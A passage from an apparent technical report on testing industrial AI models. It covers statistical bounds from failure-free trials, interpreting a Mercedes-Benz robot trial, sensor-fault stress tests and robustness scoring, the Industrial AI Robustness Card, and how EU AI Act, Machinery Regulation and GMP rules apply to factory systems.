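Defective parts that pass inspection are rare and a random audit finds few of them, so engineers can check a larger share of the parts that scored just below the rejection threshold. Suppose a line passes 10,000 parts a day, 500 of them with scores near the threshold. The plant re-examines 100 of those 500 and 95 of the other 9,500. If three of the 100 are defective, about 15 of the 500 are, because the plant checked one in five.

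Finding no defects among the 95 parts is weak evidence, because up to about 3% of the group they were drawn from could still be defective, or 300 parts a day, as the next calculation shows. After 20 days with no defects found, the limit falls to about 15 a day. This group would contain the model's confident mistakes, such as a new kind of defect that it scores as normal, so a plant should not limit the audit to doubtful cases.

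### How many trials a claim needs

If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 100 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials if none fail, and more if any do.

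| Failures in the test | Trials to show a rate below 1 in 100 | Trials to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 775 | 7,750 |

The plant should fix the number of trials in advance, because extending the test after each failure gives a mediocre model extra chances to pass. A good model can also fail the test by chance. One with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the allowed rate, has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 trials.

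What counts as a trial depends on the claim. Suppose an inspection system catches all 150 defective parts in a test that also includes thousands of good ones. Only the 150 count as trials for missed defects, so the system could still miss up to 2% of defects. On a line where 1% of parts are defective, that would be up to 20 missed defects per 100,000 parts. To show that the system misses fewer than 1 defect in 1,000, the test would need 3,000 defective parts. A line that makes 10,000 parts a day with a 0.1% defect rate takes 300 days to produce that many, which is the main practical argument for seeding.

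Repeating a test on the same parts adds less information than new parts do. If each of k parts goes through m runs, and r is the correlation between results for the same part, the effective number of trials is

km / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Testing thirty parts 100 times each gives 3,000 runs, but if r is 0.5 they are equivalent to only about 59 independent trials, so a test with no errors gives an upper bound of 5% on the error rate. The vial test had 1,410 runs on defective strips, but its effective sample size is between 141 and 1,410.

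The bound also holds only for the conditions in the sample. If 2,900 of the 3,000 clean trials took place by day and 100 at night, the upper bound for the night shift is 3%. Three shifts, four products and two machines make 24 combinations, so 3,000 trials split evenly leave 125 for each. Even if all 125 were clean, the bound for any single combination would be 2.4%.

Plants should still report results by shift, product and machine, because an average can hide a bad combination. However, some variation will be due to chance. If the true false-reject rate is 5% everywhere and each combination has 125 good parts, the worst of the 24 combinations will more likely than not show a rate of almost 9%. Engineers can retest the worst combination with new parts before looking for a cause.

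### A robot with a 96% success rate

The 96% success rate from the trial of Google DeepMind's robot model at Mercedes-Benz is an example of a result that is hard to interpret without details of the test. Google did not disclose the number of attempts, the duration or the pace of the line, 凤凰网 reported. Without a description of how the brackets, bins and light varied, nobody can tell which conditions the figure applies to.

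Suppose the robot makes 60 attempts an hour. At a 96% success rate, it fails 2.4 times an hour, or about 19 times in an eight-hour shift. If each failure takes someone two minutes to fix, the robot needs help for about 8% of the shift. Failures also compound over several steps. A job with four such steps and no recovery succeeds about 85% of the time (0.96⁴).

Recovery can change this considerably. If the robot notices every failure and a second attempt has the same, independent chance of success, each step succeeds 99.8% of the time. But if an attempt fails because a bracket reflects light badly, the second will probably fail too. If half of the failures have lasting causes like this, a retry raises the success rate to about 98% for each step and 92% for four steps.

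It also matters whether the 96% refers to single brackets or whole containers. If it refers to single brackets, a container of four is right 85% of the time. If it refers to containers of four, the rate per bracket is about 99%. A plant also needs to know whether attempts in which a person helped count as successes. The figure comes from two models working together, with Gemini Robotics 2.5 moving the arms and hands and a separate model keeping track of the overall work. A plant that uses only one of them can't assume the same result.

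Results on other tasks varied much more. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, lists several from Google's own tests of the same model on more than 200 tasks. *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, from humanoid.guide, gives company results for the earlier Gemini Robotics 2 by task and by where the robot picked things up.

| Model | Task | Success |
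|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Close the lid of a toolbox | 93% |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Take a mug off a hook and put it on a table | 75% |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Sweep rubbish into a dustpan | 52% |
| Gemini Robotics 2 | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| Gemini Robotics 2 | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| Gemini Robotics 2 | Pick up from a shelf | 76% |
| Gemini Robotics 2 | Pick up from a table | 68% |
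| Gemini Robotics 2 | Pick up from the floor | 46% |

The three pick-up results come from the same type of robot with the same hands, so changing where the object starts can lower the score by 30 points. The objects may also have differed between the three places. In a plant, moving a bin from a shelf to the floor therefore calls for a new test.

Newer versions do perform better, but the gains are hard to transfer to a new job. The model closes the toolbox 93% of the time, up from 0% for its predecessor. However, the older figures include a 32% success rate on a dustpan task, while the baseline for the newer dustpan test was 0%, probably because the tests used different hands or a different version of the task. Two tasks with nearly the same description can therefore give very different results, so a buyer needs a test with the plant's own parts.

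These figures are broken down by task and starting position, but they do not isolate the effects of a moved camera, different light or unfamiliar objects. A plant can measure those effects by changing one condition at a time and comparing each result with the normal setup. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in success rate from 96% to 90%, it needs about 280 attempts in each condition. Testing the normal setup and four changes (camera, light, objects and starting positions) would take 1,400 attempts, or about 23 hours at 60 an hour. The plant should alternate between conditions so that gripper wear does not make the last one look worst. It should also test a few combinations, because a robot may work with a shifted camera in bright light but fail with it at dusk.

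Safety incidents need to be counted separately from task success. If the robot completes 1,000 attempts without touching anyone, the upper bound on the rate of such contacts is 3 in 1,000 attempts, or one every five and a half hours at this pace. No plant would accept that as proof of safety, so success trials can't replace speed limits, protective stops and the other measures that protect people.

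### Why projects fail

Most of this evidence suggests that models often do worse when conditions change, but many people who install such systems blame other problems for failures. Chayanam (2026), in *Governed Action At Machine Speed*, argues that failures on the plant floor result more often from disconnected systems, slow governance, poor adoption and unclear ownership than from bad algorithms. Raveling (2026), in *Preparing for Artificial Intelligence*, an article linked to an association of control-system integrators, says that success depends on data quality, process understanding and cybersecurity.

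It is hard to say which cause of failure is most common, because there are few good counts of failed projects. Systems integrators see the projects that fail during integration, while machine-learning researchers mostly see those in which accuracy falls. Published deployments are also a poor sample, because companies have little reason to write up cancelled projects.

The kitchen-hood line had both kinds of problem. Glare made the defect model perform worse, which is a failure to generalise. The other problems would have remained even with a perfect defect model. The control programs of two robots used the same names for their messages, and neither robot worked reliably until the engineers separated them. Parts of the hood were out of the arm's reach. Operators had to start the software's components by hand in the right order, until Ünal and colleagues replaced this with a single button.

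The best evidence on adoption is the 23% override rate mentioned earlier, which Gu and colleagues measured over six months at one plant. The rate is approximate, since 3 of the 15 models would be 20% and 4 would be 27%. The researchers treat the overrides as a matter of trust, and they now give closeness to usual practice half the weight when scoring new models. This may well make operators more comfortable, but it also limits how far a model can improve on that practice. An override alone is not enough to tell whether the operator or the model was right, because operators may know something that the sensors do not measure.

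The two explanations also overlap. If the maintenance department does not share its records, a soft sensor never receives the date of the last tool change. Its estimates go wrong after every change, and an engineer who sees only the errors will conclude that the model does not generalise. The cause is a dispute over data, so more training on the same inputs won't fix the errors.

It helps to measure each step from detection to action separately. Suppose a model detects 90% of coming bearing failures, 95% of its warnings reach a planner in time, and planners act on half of those. The plant prevents 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.50 = 43% of failures. Detecting every failure would raise this only to 48%, while acting on 90% of the timely warnings would raise it to 77%. If the model detected only 40% of failures in the plant, the plant would prevent 19%. Restoring detection to 90% would then help more than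 persuading planners to act on more warnings.

A plant can get these numbers by keeping the original model running in the background after a disappointing project and comparing its outputs with what happened. The table shows how to read the result.

| | Staff acted on the outputs | Staff ignored or never received them |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy held up | The decision may have been worth little to the plant | Integration or adoption is the likely cause |
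| Accuracy fell | The model or its data are the likely cause | Both need work, and staff may have been right to ignore it |

The background run works best for predictions that don't change the outcome, such as quality estimates. If a warning leads staff to replace a bearing, they also need to examine the old one to check whether the warning was right. When an operator overrides a suggested setting, the plant can record the reason and the quality of the parts that followed, then compare that quality with similar cases in which the operator accepted the setting.

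A company with many similar lines could assign improvements at random. Some lines would get a model retrained on local data, while others would keep the old model but get better links to the maintenance system and more staff training. If the company registered every line at the start and counted those that later dropped out, it would learn which kind of help prevented more failures.

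## Stress tests and the evidence that standards and law require

A plant trial tests a model only under the conditions that happen to occur while it lasts. If no sensor fails in those weeks, engineers learn nothing about how the model copes with a failed sensor. In a stress test they create the problem themselves, usually by altering recorded data:

1. Choose a disturbance that could occur in the plant, such as a thermometer that reads too high.
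2. Decide how large it could realistically become, for example five degrees, and call that severity 1.
3. Apply it to the test data at increasing severities from 0 to 1.
4. Plot the model's performance against the severity.

The curve is useful for maintenance as well as for choosing a model. If errors become unacceptable at an offset of three degrees, the plant has to recalibrate its thermometers before they drift that far.

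### Ten simulated sensor faults

*Quantifying Robustness* (Windmann, Boschmann and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to models that forecast sensor readings. The researchers simulated ten disturbances: a constant offset, a weakening signal, noise, a sensor stuck at one value, missing data, temporarily faster sampling, temporarily slower sampling, a single extreme reading, a switch that reports an impossible state, and a switch that flips back and forth. Each disturbance affected 10% of the sensors. They scaled every sensor's readings to a standard deviation of 1, so noise at severity 1 was about as large as a sensor's normal variation.

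For each severity, they calculated

relative performance = error on the original data / error on the disturbed data

A value of 0.5 means that the disturbance doubled the error. The score for one disturbance is the average value over all severities from 0 to 1, and the overall robustness score is the product of these scores. The researchers multiplied the scores because an average could hide a complete failure under one disturbance.

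The study covered more than 10,000 models of nine types, trained on six datasets. Each model received 90 consecutive readings from every sensor and forecast the next 30. The largest industrial dataset came from a scaled-down water treatment plant with 52 signals, and another came from a water circulation test rig. The others covered electricity use, electrical transformers (at two time resolutions) and drinking water, and none of the six came from a manufacturing line.

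The table gives the average results. The error is the mean squared error on scaled data, where always forecasting the average would give roughly 1.

| Model | Type | Error | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | Linear | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Informer | Attention | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Transformer | Attention | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| RIMs | Modular recurrent | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| MLP | Simple neural network | 0.39 | 0.46 |
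| TCN | Convolutional | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| GRU | Recurrent | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| LSTM | Recurrent | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Mamba | State-space | 0.72 | 0.52 |

The most accurate model had the lowest robustness score, and the LSTM had the highest despite a fairly large error. Windmann and colleagues suggest that recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which process readings in order, do well because they give more weight to recent readings, so a disturbance earlier in the window matters less. Missing data did the most harm overall.

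This ranking doesn't mean that a plant with unreliable sensors should choose the LSTM, because the score is relative to each model's own error on clean data. The same increase in error lowers the score less for a model that starts with a high error. If the ten disturbances contributed equally to the scores in the table, each would raise DLinear's error to about 0.29 and the LSTM's to about 0.52, leaving DLinear far more accurate. If a single disturbance caused all the degradation, the errors under it would be about 0.94 for DLinear and 0.78 for the LSTM, and the LSTM would be better. These are rough calculations from averages, but they show why a buyer needs the errors themselves as well as the ratio.

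The scores also vary widely between datasets. The LSTM's score had a standard deviation of 0.34, almost as large as the gap between its score and DLinear's.

DLinear was the model least robust to simulated faults but most robust to whatever really changed between the validation and test periods. Its error was only 19% higher in the test period than in the validation period, while the LSTM's nearly doubled.

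### What one score can hide

Suppose engineers test two models with a thermometer offset, where severity 1 means five degrees. Model A gets steadily worse as the offset grows, while Model B is unaffected until the offset reaches 3.75 degrees, when its performance drops sharply.

| Severity | Offset | Relative performance, A | Relative performance, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 °C | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 °C | 0.80 | 1.00 |
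| 0.7 | 3.5 °C | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 4 °C | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 5 °C | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Both models score 0.80, but B's errors suddenly become five times as large once the thermometers are three degrees off. A plant should therefore choose B if it recalibrates its thermometers before then, and A if it might overlook a larger offset.

A and B get equal scores partly because the score averages ratios that can't fall below zero. When the error grows from five to fifty times normal, the ratio drops only from 0.20 to 0.02. Averaging the errors instead gives 1.3 times the normal error for A and twice the normal error for B.

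Multiplying the scores for several disturbances creates another ambiguity. Ten disturbances with a score of 0.9 each give an overall score of 0.35, and so do nine harmless disturbances and one with a score of 0.35. Engineers should therefore keep the separate curves and mark on each one the severity at which the model becomes unacceptable. They also need closely spaced test points, since a test of B at severities 0, 0.35 and 0.7 would miss the collapse.

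### The operating range

A stress test needs a declared operating range, which separates the conditions in which the model has to work from those in which someone should switch it off. In the *Industrial AI Robustness Card*, Windmann and colleagues suggest defining this range either by setting limits for each sensor or by estimating how densely the training data cover each combination of readings.

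Separate limits on each sensor are easy to explain to operators, but they can allow combinations that are missing from the training data. Suppose half of the training recordings come from a motor running at about 900 rpm and 90% load, and the other half from about 2,700 rpm and 30% load. Limits of 800 to 2,800 rpm and 20% to 100% load cover all of these recordings, but they also allow 2,700 rpm at 90% load, even though no recording combines high speed with high load.

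A kernel density estimate detects such gaps. It places a small bell curve on every training example and averages their heights at the new reading x:

density(x) = average over training examples xᵢ of exp(−d(x, xᵢ)²/2)

Here d is the distance in units of the curve's width, and the formula leaves out a constant factor. With widths of 300 rpm and 10 percentage points of load, the density is about 0.5 at the centre of each group. A reading at 2,700 rpm and 90% load is six widths from both groups, so its density is about 0.00000002.

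A low density means only that a combination is unfamiliar. At 1,800 rpm and 60% load, halfway between the groups, the density is about 0.0001, but the model may still work well there because it only has to interpolate. Engineers can check this with a few recordings, and such gaps are a good place to look for new test scenarios.

Both methods become harder to use with many sensors. Setting separate limits for each sensor leads to frequent false alarms, just as running separate drift tests does. The amount of data needed for density estimates grows rapidly with the number of sensors, so engineers usually have to restrict these estimates to a few important quantities, such as speed, load and temperature.

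### The Industrial AI Robustness Card

Windmann and colleagues designed the card, published in December 2025, as a form for developers to fill in for each model version. Their example is a soft sensor that forecasts the penicillin concentration in a fermenter, and all its data come from a simulation of an industrial fermenter.

| Field | What developers record | Penicillin example |
|---|---|---|
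| General information | Versions of model and data, date, provider, place of use | An LSTM that uses 90 time steps to forecast the next 30 |
| Intended use | What the model is for and what it is not for | Research on simulated fermentations, not production or automatic control |
| Data | Origin, quality, preparation, operating range | Simulated fermentation runs |
| Evaluation | Accuracy, uncertainty and results under stress | Noise, missing sensors and injected faults |
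| Limitations | Known gaps in the data and tests | No long periods of fouling, rare mechanical faults or disturbances in the feed |

The paper also explains how to produce the entries. Developers fix the random seeds, record the software versions and split the data by time or batch, with a gap between the parts. They take stress scenarios from real data where possible and simulate faults only where real examples are scarce. They also report how far each scenario's data lie from the training data, and the coverage and width of the prediction intervals. In the penicillin case, most of the work went into organising the data and scenarios. Software could then generate the card automatically, so updating it after each retraining should take little work.

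The card specifies what to measure but sets no pass marks. The researchers say developers should ideally set acceptance thresholds beforehand, but a model could fail every scenario and still have a complete card. The penicillin case shows that the card can be filled in, but not that the soft sensor would work in a real fermenter. The card also describes only the model. A buyer still needs to know what the surrounding system does when a sensor fails, for example whether it warns an operator or keeps using the last reading.

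### Which factory systems are high-risk

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets its most detailed robustness rules for systems it classifies as high-risk. A system can fall into this class either because it serves a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III or because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs a third-party conformity assessment.

The law firm William Fry lists the areas in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Ordinary factory production is not among them, but a factory system could still fall under one of these areas through a second function. For example, the rules on employment could apply to an inspection camera that also rated operators' performance.

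The second route depends on what counts as a safety component. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed this class. A component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Systems used solely for convenience, optimisation or the non-safety aspects of quality control do not count, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

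The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples, though they date from May, before the amendment. They count drift, false alarms and missed detections as possible malfunctions. They also treat maintenance software as having a safety function if skipping the maintenance could injure someone. The table applies these tests to factory systems. The robot and pressure examples come from the guidelines, and the burner example adapts one about household gas appliances.

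| System | Safety component? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Camera that slows a robot when a person enters its cell | Yes | Its purpose is to prevent injury |
| Model that predicts a runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown | Yes | Its purpose is to prevent an accident |
| Model that detects wear in a crane's brake | Yes | A missed repair could injure someone |
| Model that detects wear in a bearing whose failure only stops the line | No | The loss is purely financial |
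| Camera that rejects shavers with smudged print | No | The defect affects only appearance |
| Software that saves fuel in a gas burner | It depends | Yes, if a malfunction could cause a fire or carbon monoxide |

The definition covers danger to property, so it may include a bearing whose failure would wreck the machine. A camera that inspects brake discs checks a safety-related quality, which the exemption for quality control does not cover. But the camera is not a component of the brake disc, so it may still fall outside the definition.

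A safety component is high-risk under this route only if the product also needs a third-party assessment. According to the draft guidelines, a manufacturer can't avoid the classification by choosing to assess its own product under official standards. Secure Privacy reports that the Commission promised final guidelines by the end of 2026.

Most of the models in earlier sections, which diagnose bearings, inspect surfaces or estimate quality, are therefore probably not high-risk. The law doesn't require their owners to produce the evidence below, although a customer may ask for it in a contract.

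### What the Act requires, and from when

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their life, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured this. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in their environment. Providers may achieve this through backup systems and fail-safe plans. They must also manage risks, keep technical documentation and monitor the system after its sale.

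None of these rules specifies how much accuracy a system may lose when a sensor drifts. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the rules. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, but they are late. The delay is one of the main reasons the EU gave for postponing the high-risk rules, which were originally due in August 2026 for Annex III systems and August 2027 for regulated products.

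| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The new Machinery Regulation applies |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to regulated products and their safety components |

Systems already on the market before the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The European Parliament and Council explain that one unit sold before that date exempts later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. They do not mention retraining. Replacing only the training data might not count as a design change, but a provider who relies on this should document the argument for it.

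For systems that do fall under the rules, the Act lets providers make a change without a new assessment if they described the change and its effect on performance in the original one. A provider who expects to retrain a model every month therefore has good reason to document the procedure, limits and tests before the first sale.

### Machinery that learns

Robots, presses and packaging machines fall under the EU's Machinery Regulation. It requires an outside assessment for safety components that use machine learning to ensure a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". This clearly covers a person detector that keeps learning on the factory floor, but it is less clear whether it covers one that no longer changes after training.

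Under the Digital Omnibus, most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the Act's rules on accuracy, robustness, quality management and monitoring after sale. The effect will depend on what the Commission writes, as the French organisation EUROGIP notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

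Between January 2027 and August 2028, manufacturers will have to meet the regulation's general safety requirements without detailed rules for AI. Once standards written for the AI Act exist, manufacturers may use them as evidence. The change applies only to machinery, so a learned safety component in pressure equipment remains directly under the AI Act.

### Soft sensors in drug making

The Act does not support the card's claim that soft sensors which inform manufacturing decisions, batch release or dosing in the pharmaceutical industry will "very likely" be high-risk under Annex III. Annex III has no entry for drug production, and medicines are not among the regulated products covered by the second route to high-risk status. A soft sensor could be high-risk for another reason, for instance if it triggered the emergency shutdown of a pressurised reactor, or if "dosing" meant controlling an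 infusion pump, which is a medical device. The soft sensor in the penicillin example does neither, since it only forecasts a concentration.

Drug makers still face demanding rules from another source. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft from July 2025, would add AI to the EU's guidance on good manufacturing practice. It covers models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, so it would probably apply to a penicillin sensor that influenced real batches.

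The draft accepts only static models for these critical uses, meaning models that do not change while in use. Models that keep learning automatically "should not be used". A company could retrain a model offline, but it would have to document each change and evaluate whether the model needs a new test. Retraining every five batches, as in the Merck study, would require about 36 evaluations a year.

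Several of the draft's requirements address problems that earlier sections described:

- A model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company has to measure that process first.
- Test data must cover every relevant subgroup, such as each site or type of defect, with enough examples for adequate statistical confidence.
- Physical objects used in the final test must not have appeared in training or validation, unless the features are independent.
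- The company must regularly monitor performance and check for drift in the inputs. A change of lighting is the draft's own example of something that monitoring should detect.
- If confidence is very low, the company should consider having the model return "undecided".

The rule on physical objects would exclude most of the bearing tests that Vieira and colleagues criticised. The rule on low confidence protects less, because models can make wrong predictions with high confidence after a shift.

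The ban on continuous learning may be dropped. The consultation closed in October 2025, and many respondents wanted rules based on risk instead of bans on particular technologies, according to GMP Publishing. The European Medicines Agency held a workshop in the summer of 2026 to reconsider the exclusions. IntuitionLabs (2026) reported in August that there was still no final version. Until then, the main guidance is a general annex on computer systems, last substantially updated in 2011, according to European Pharmaceutical Review.

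The case for banning automatic updates is that a company can't validate a version that doesn't exist yet, and that updates can teach a model to treat a fault as normal. But frozen models become outdated. In the Pharmaceutical Online interview *Is Your AI Model Trustworthy And Credible In GMP Processes?*, Gillian Buckley of the American drug makers' association PhRMA argued that models "generally become stronger over time" because experience with them builds confidence. However, users can gain confidence in a model while its accuracy falls, and every model lost accuracy on the ageing gas sensors. Retraining models offline and testing each version before release avoids most of these problems, and the draft already allows it.

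### Standards for robustness and functional safety

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have published two documents on the robustness of neural networks. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, from 2021, gives an overview of assessment methods. ISO/IEC 24029-2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, which prove properties mathematically. Two broader standards, ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001, cover AI risk management in organisations. Windmann and colleagues find that the broader standards prescribe no concrete robustness measures or test scenarios, and that the more technical standards often emphasise guarantees that don't suit typical industrial models.

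Functional safety is an older field that deals with equipment that must work to prevent an accident, such as an emergency stop. Its basic standard, IEC 61508, sets target failure rates for four levels of safety. At the least strict level, a function in continuous use must average less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 300,000 hours without such a failure, or 34 years on one machine.

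Manufacturers normally calculate the rate of random hardware failures from component data instead of waiting that long. They control software errors through strict rules for specifying, writing and reviewing the code. A learned model fits poorly into this system because nobody wrote its rules and no reviewer can check them line by line. ISO/IEC TR 5469, from 2024, discusses how AI could be used in safety functions, but as a technical report it contains no binding requirements.

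One common solution is to keep the learned model out of the safety function. A robot can plan its movements with a neural network while a conventional controller limits its speed and a light curtain stops it when someone comes near. The manufacturer then has to prove the safety of the controller and the curtain, and the network's errors delay production instead of injuring people.

### Proofs and tests

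Formal verification can establish that a model's output stays within certain bounds for every input in a defined set, whereas a stress test checks only selected inputs. Suppose a linear soft sensor's viscosity estimate rises by 0.4 units for each degree on one thermometer and falls by 0.3 for each degree on another. If each thermometer can be wrong by up to one degree, the estimate can change by at most 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 units. The limit holds for every combination of these errors and is below the 0.75 units that count as a good prediction in the earlier example.

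The worst case can also be far from anything a plant will experience. For example, a sensor might have 50 inputs, each of which changes the estimate by 0.1 units per degree. If every input can be off by one degree, the worst-case error is 5 units. If the errors are independent and spread evenly between minus one and plus one, the typical error is only about 0.4. If no shared cause, such as a faulty power supply, can push all the inputs the same way, a manufacturer who required a proof for the worst case would reject a sensor that works well.

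Neural networks can also take a lot of computation to verify. Many of their neurons pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. If 30 neurons could do either within the permitted range of inputs, there are more than a billion combinations to check. Verification software can rule out many of these or calculate looser bounds on the network's output, but those bounds may be too wide to prove a true claim.

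More fundamentally, a proof covers only the changes that someone has described mathematically. It is easy to describe a sensor error of up to one degree, but very hard to describe every way a new lamp could change the reflections on a metal part. Proving that a model's answer is stable also doesn't show that it is correct. If a model classifies a damaged bearing as healthy, a proof that small disturbances leave the answer unchanged shows only that the model will keep making the mistake. And if a customer tightens the standard for scratches, answers that used to be correct can become wrong even though the proof is still valid.

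Much academic work on robustness looks for tiny, deliberately chosen input changes that fool a model. Windmann and colleagues object that such changes rarely occur naturally, which is a good reason not to use them to predict the effects of wear or dirt. These changes still matter where someone might manipulate the inputs, for example to get a delivery accepted that would otherwise be rejected.

For most inspection models, soft sensors and maintenance models, engineers should spend most of their effort on empirical tests. They are mainly unsure which changes will occur and how the model will react, and they can learn more about this from recordings of real machines than from a proof about an assumed set of errors. Formal verification is worth the effort when the model is small and has few inputs, and a single failure could injure someone. It also suits the simple software around a larger model,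 such as a limiter that keeps every recommended temperature between two fixed values.
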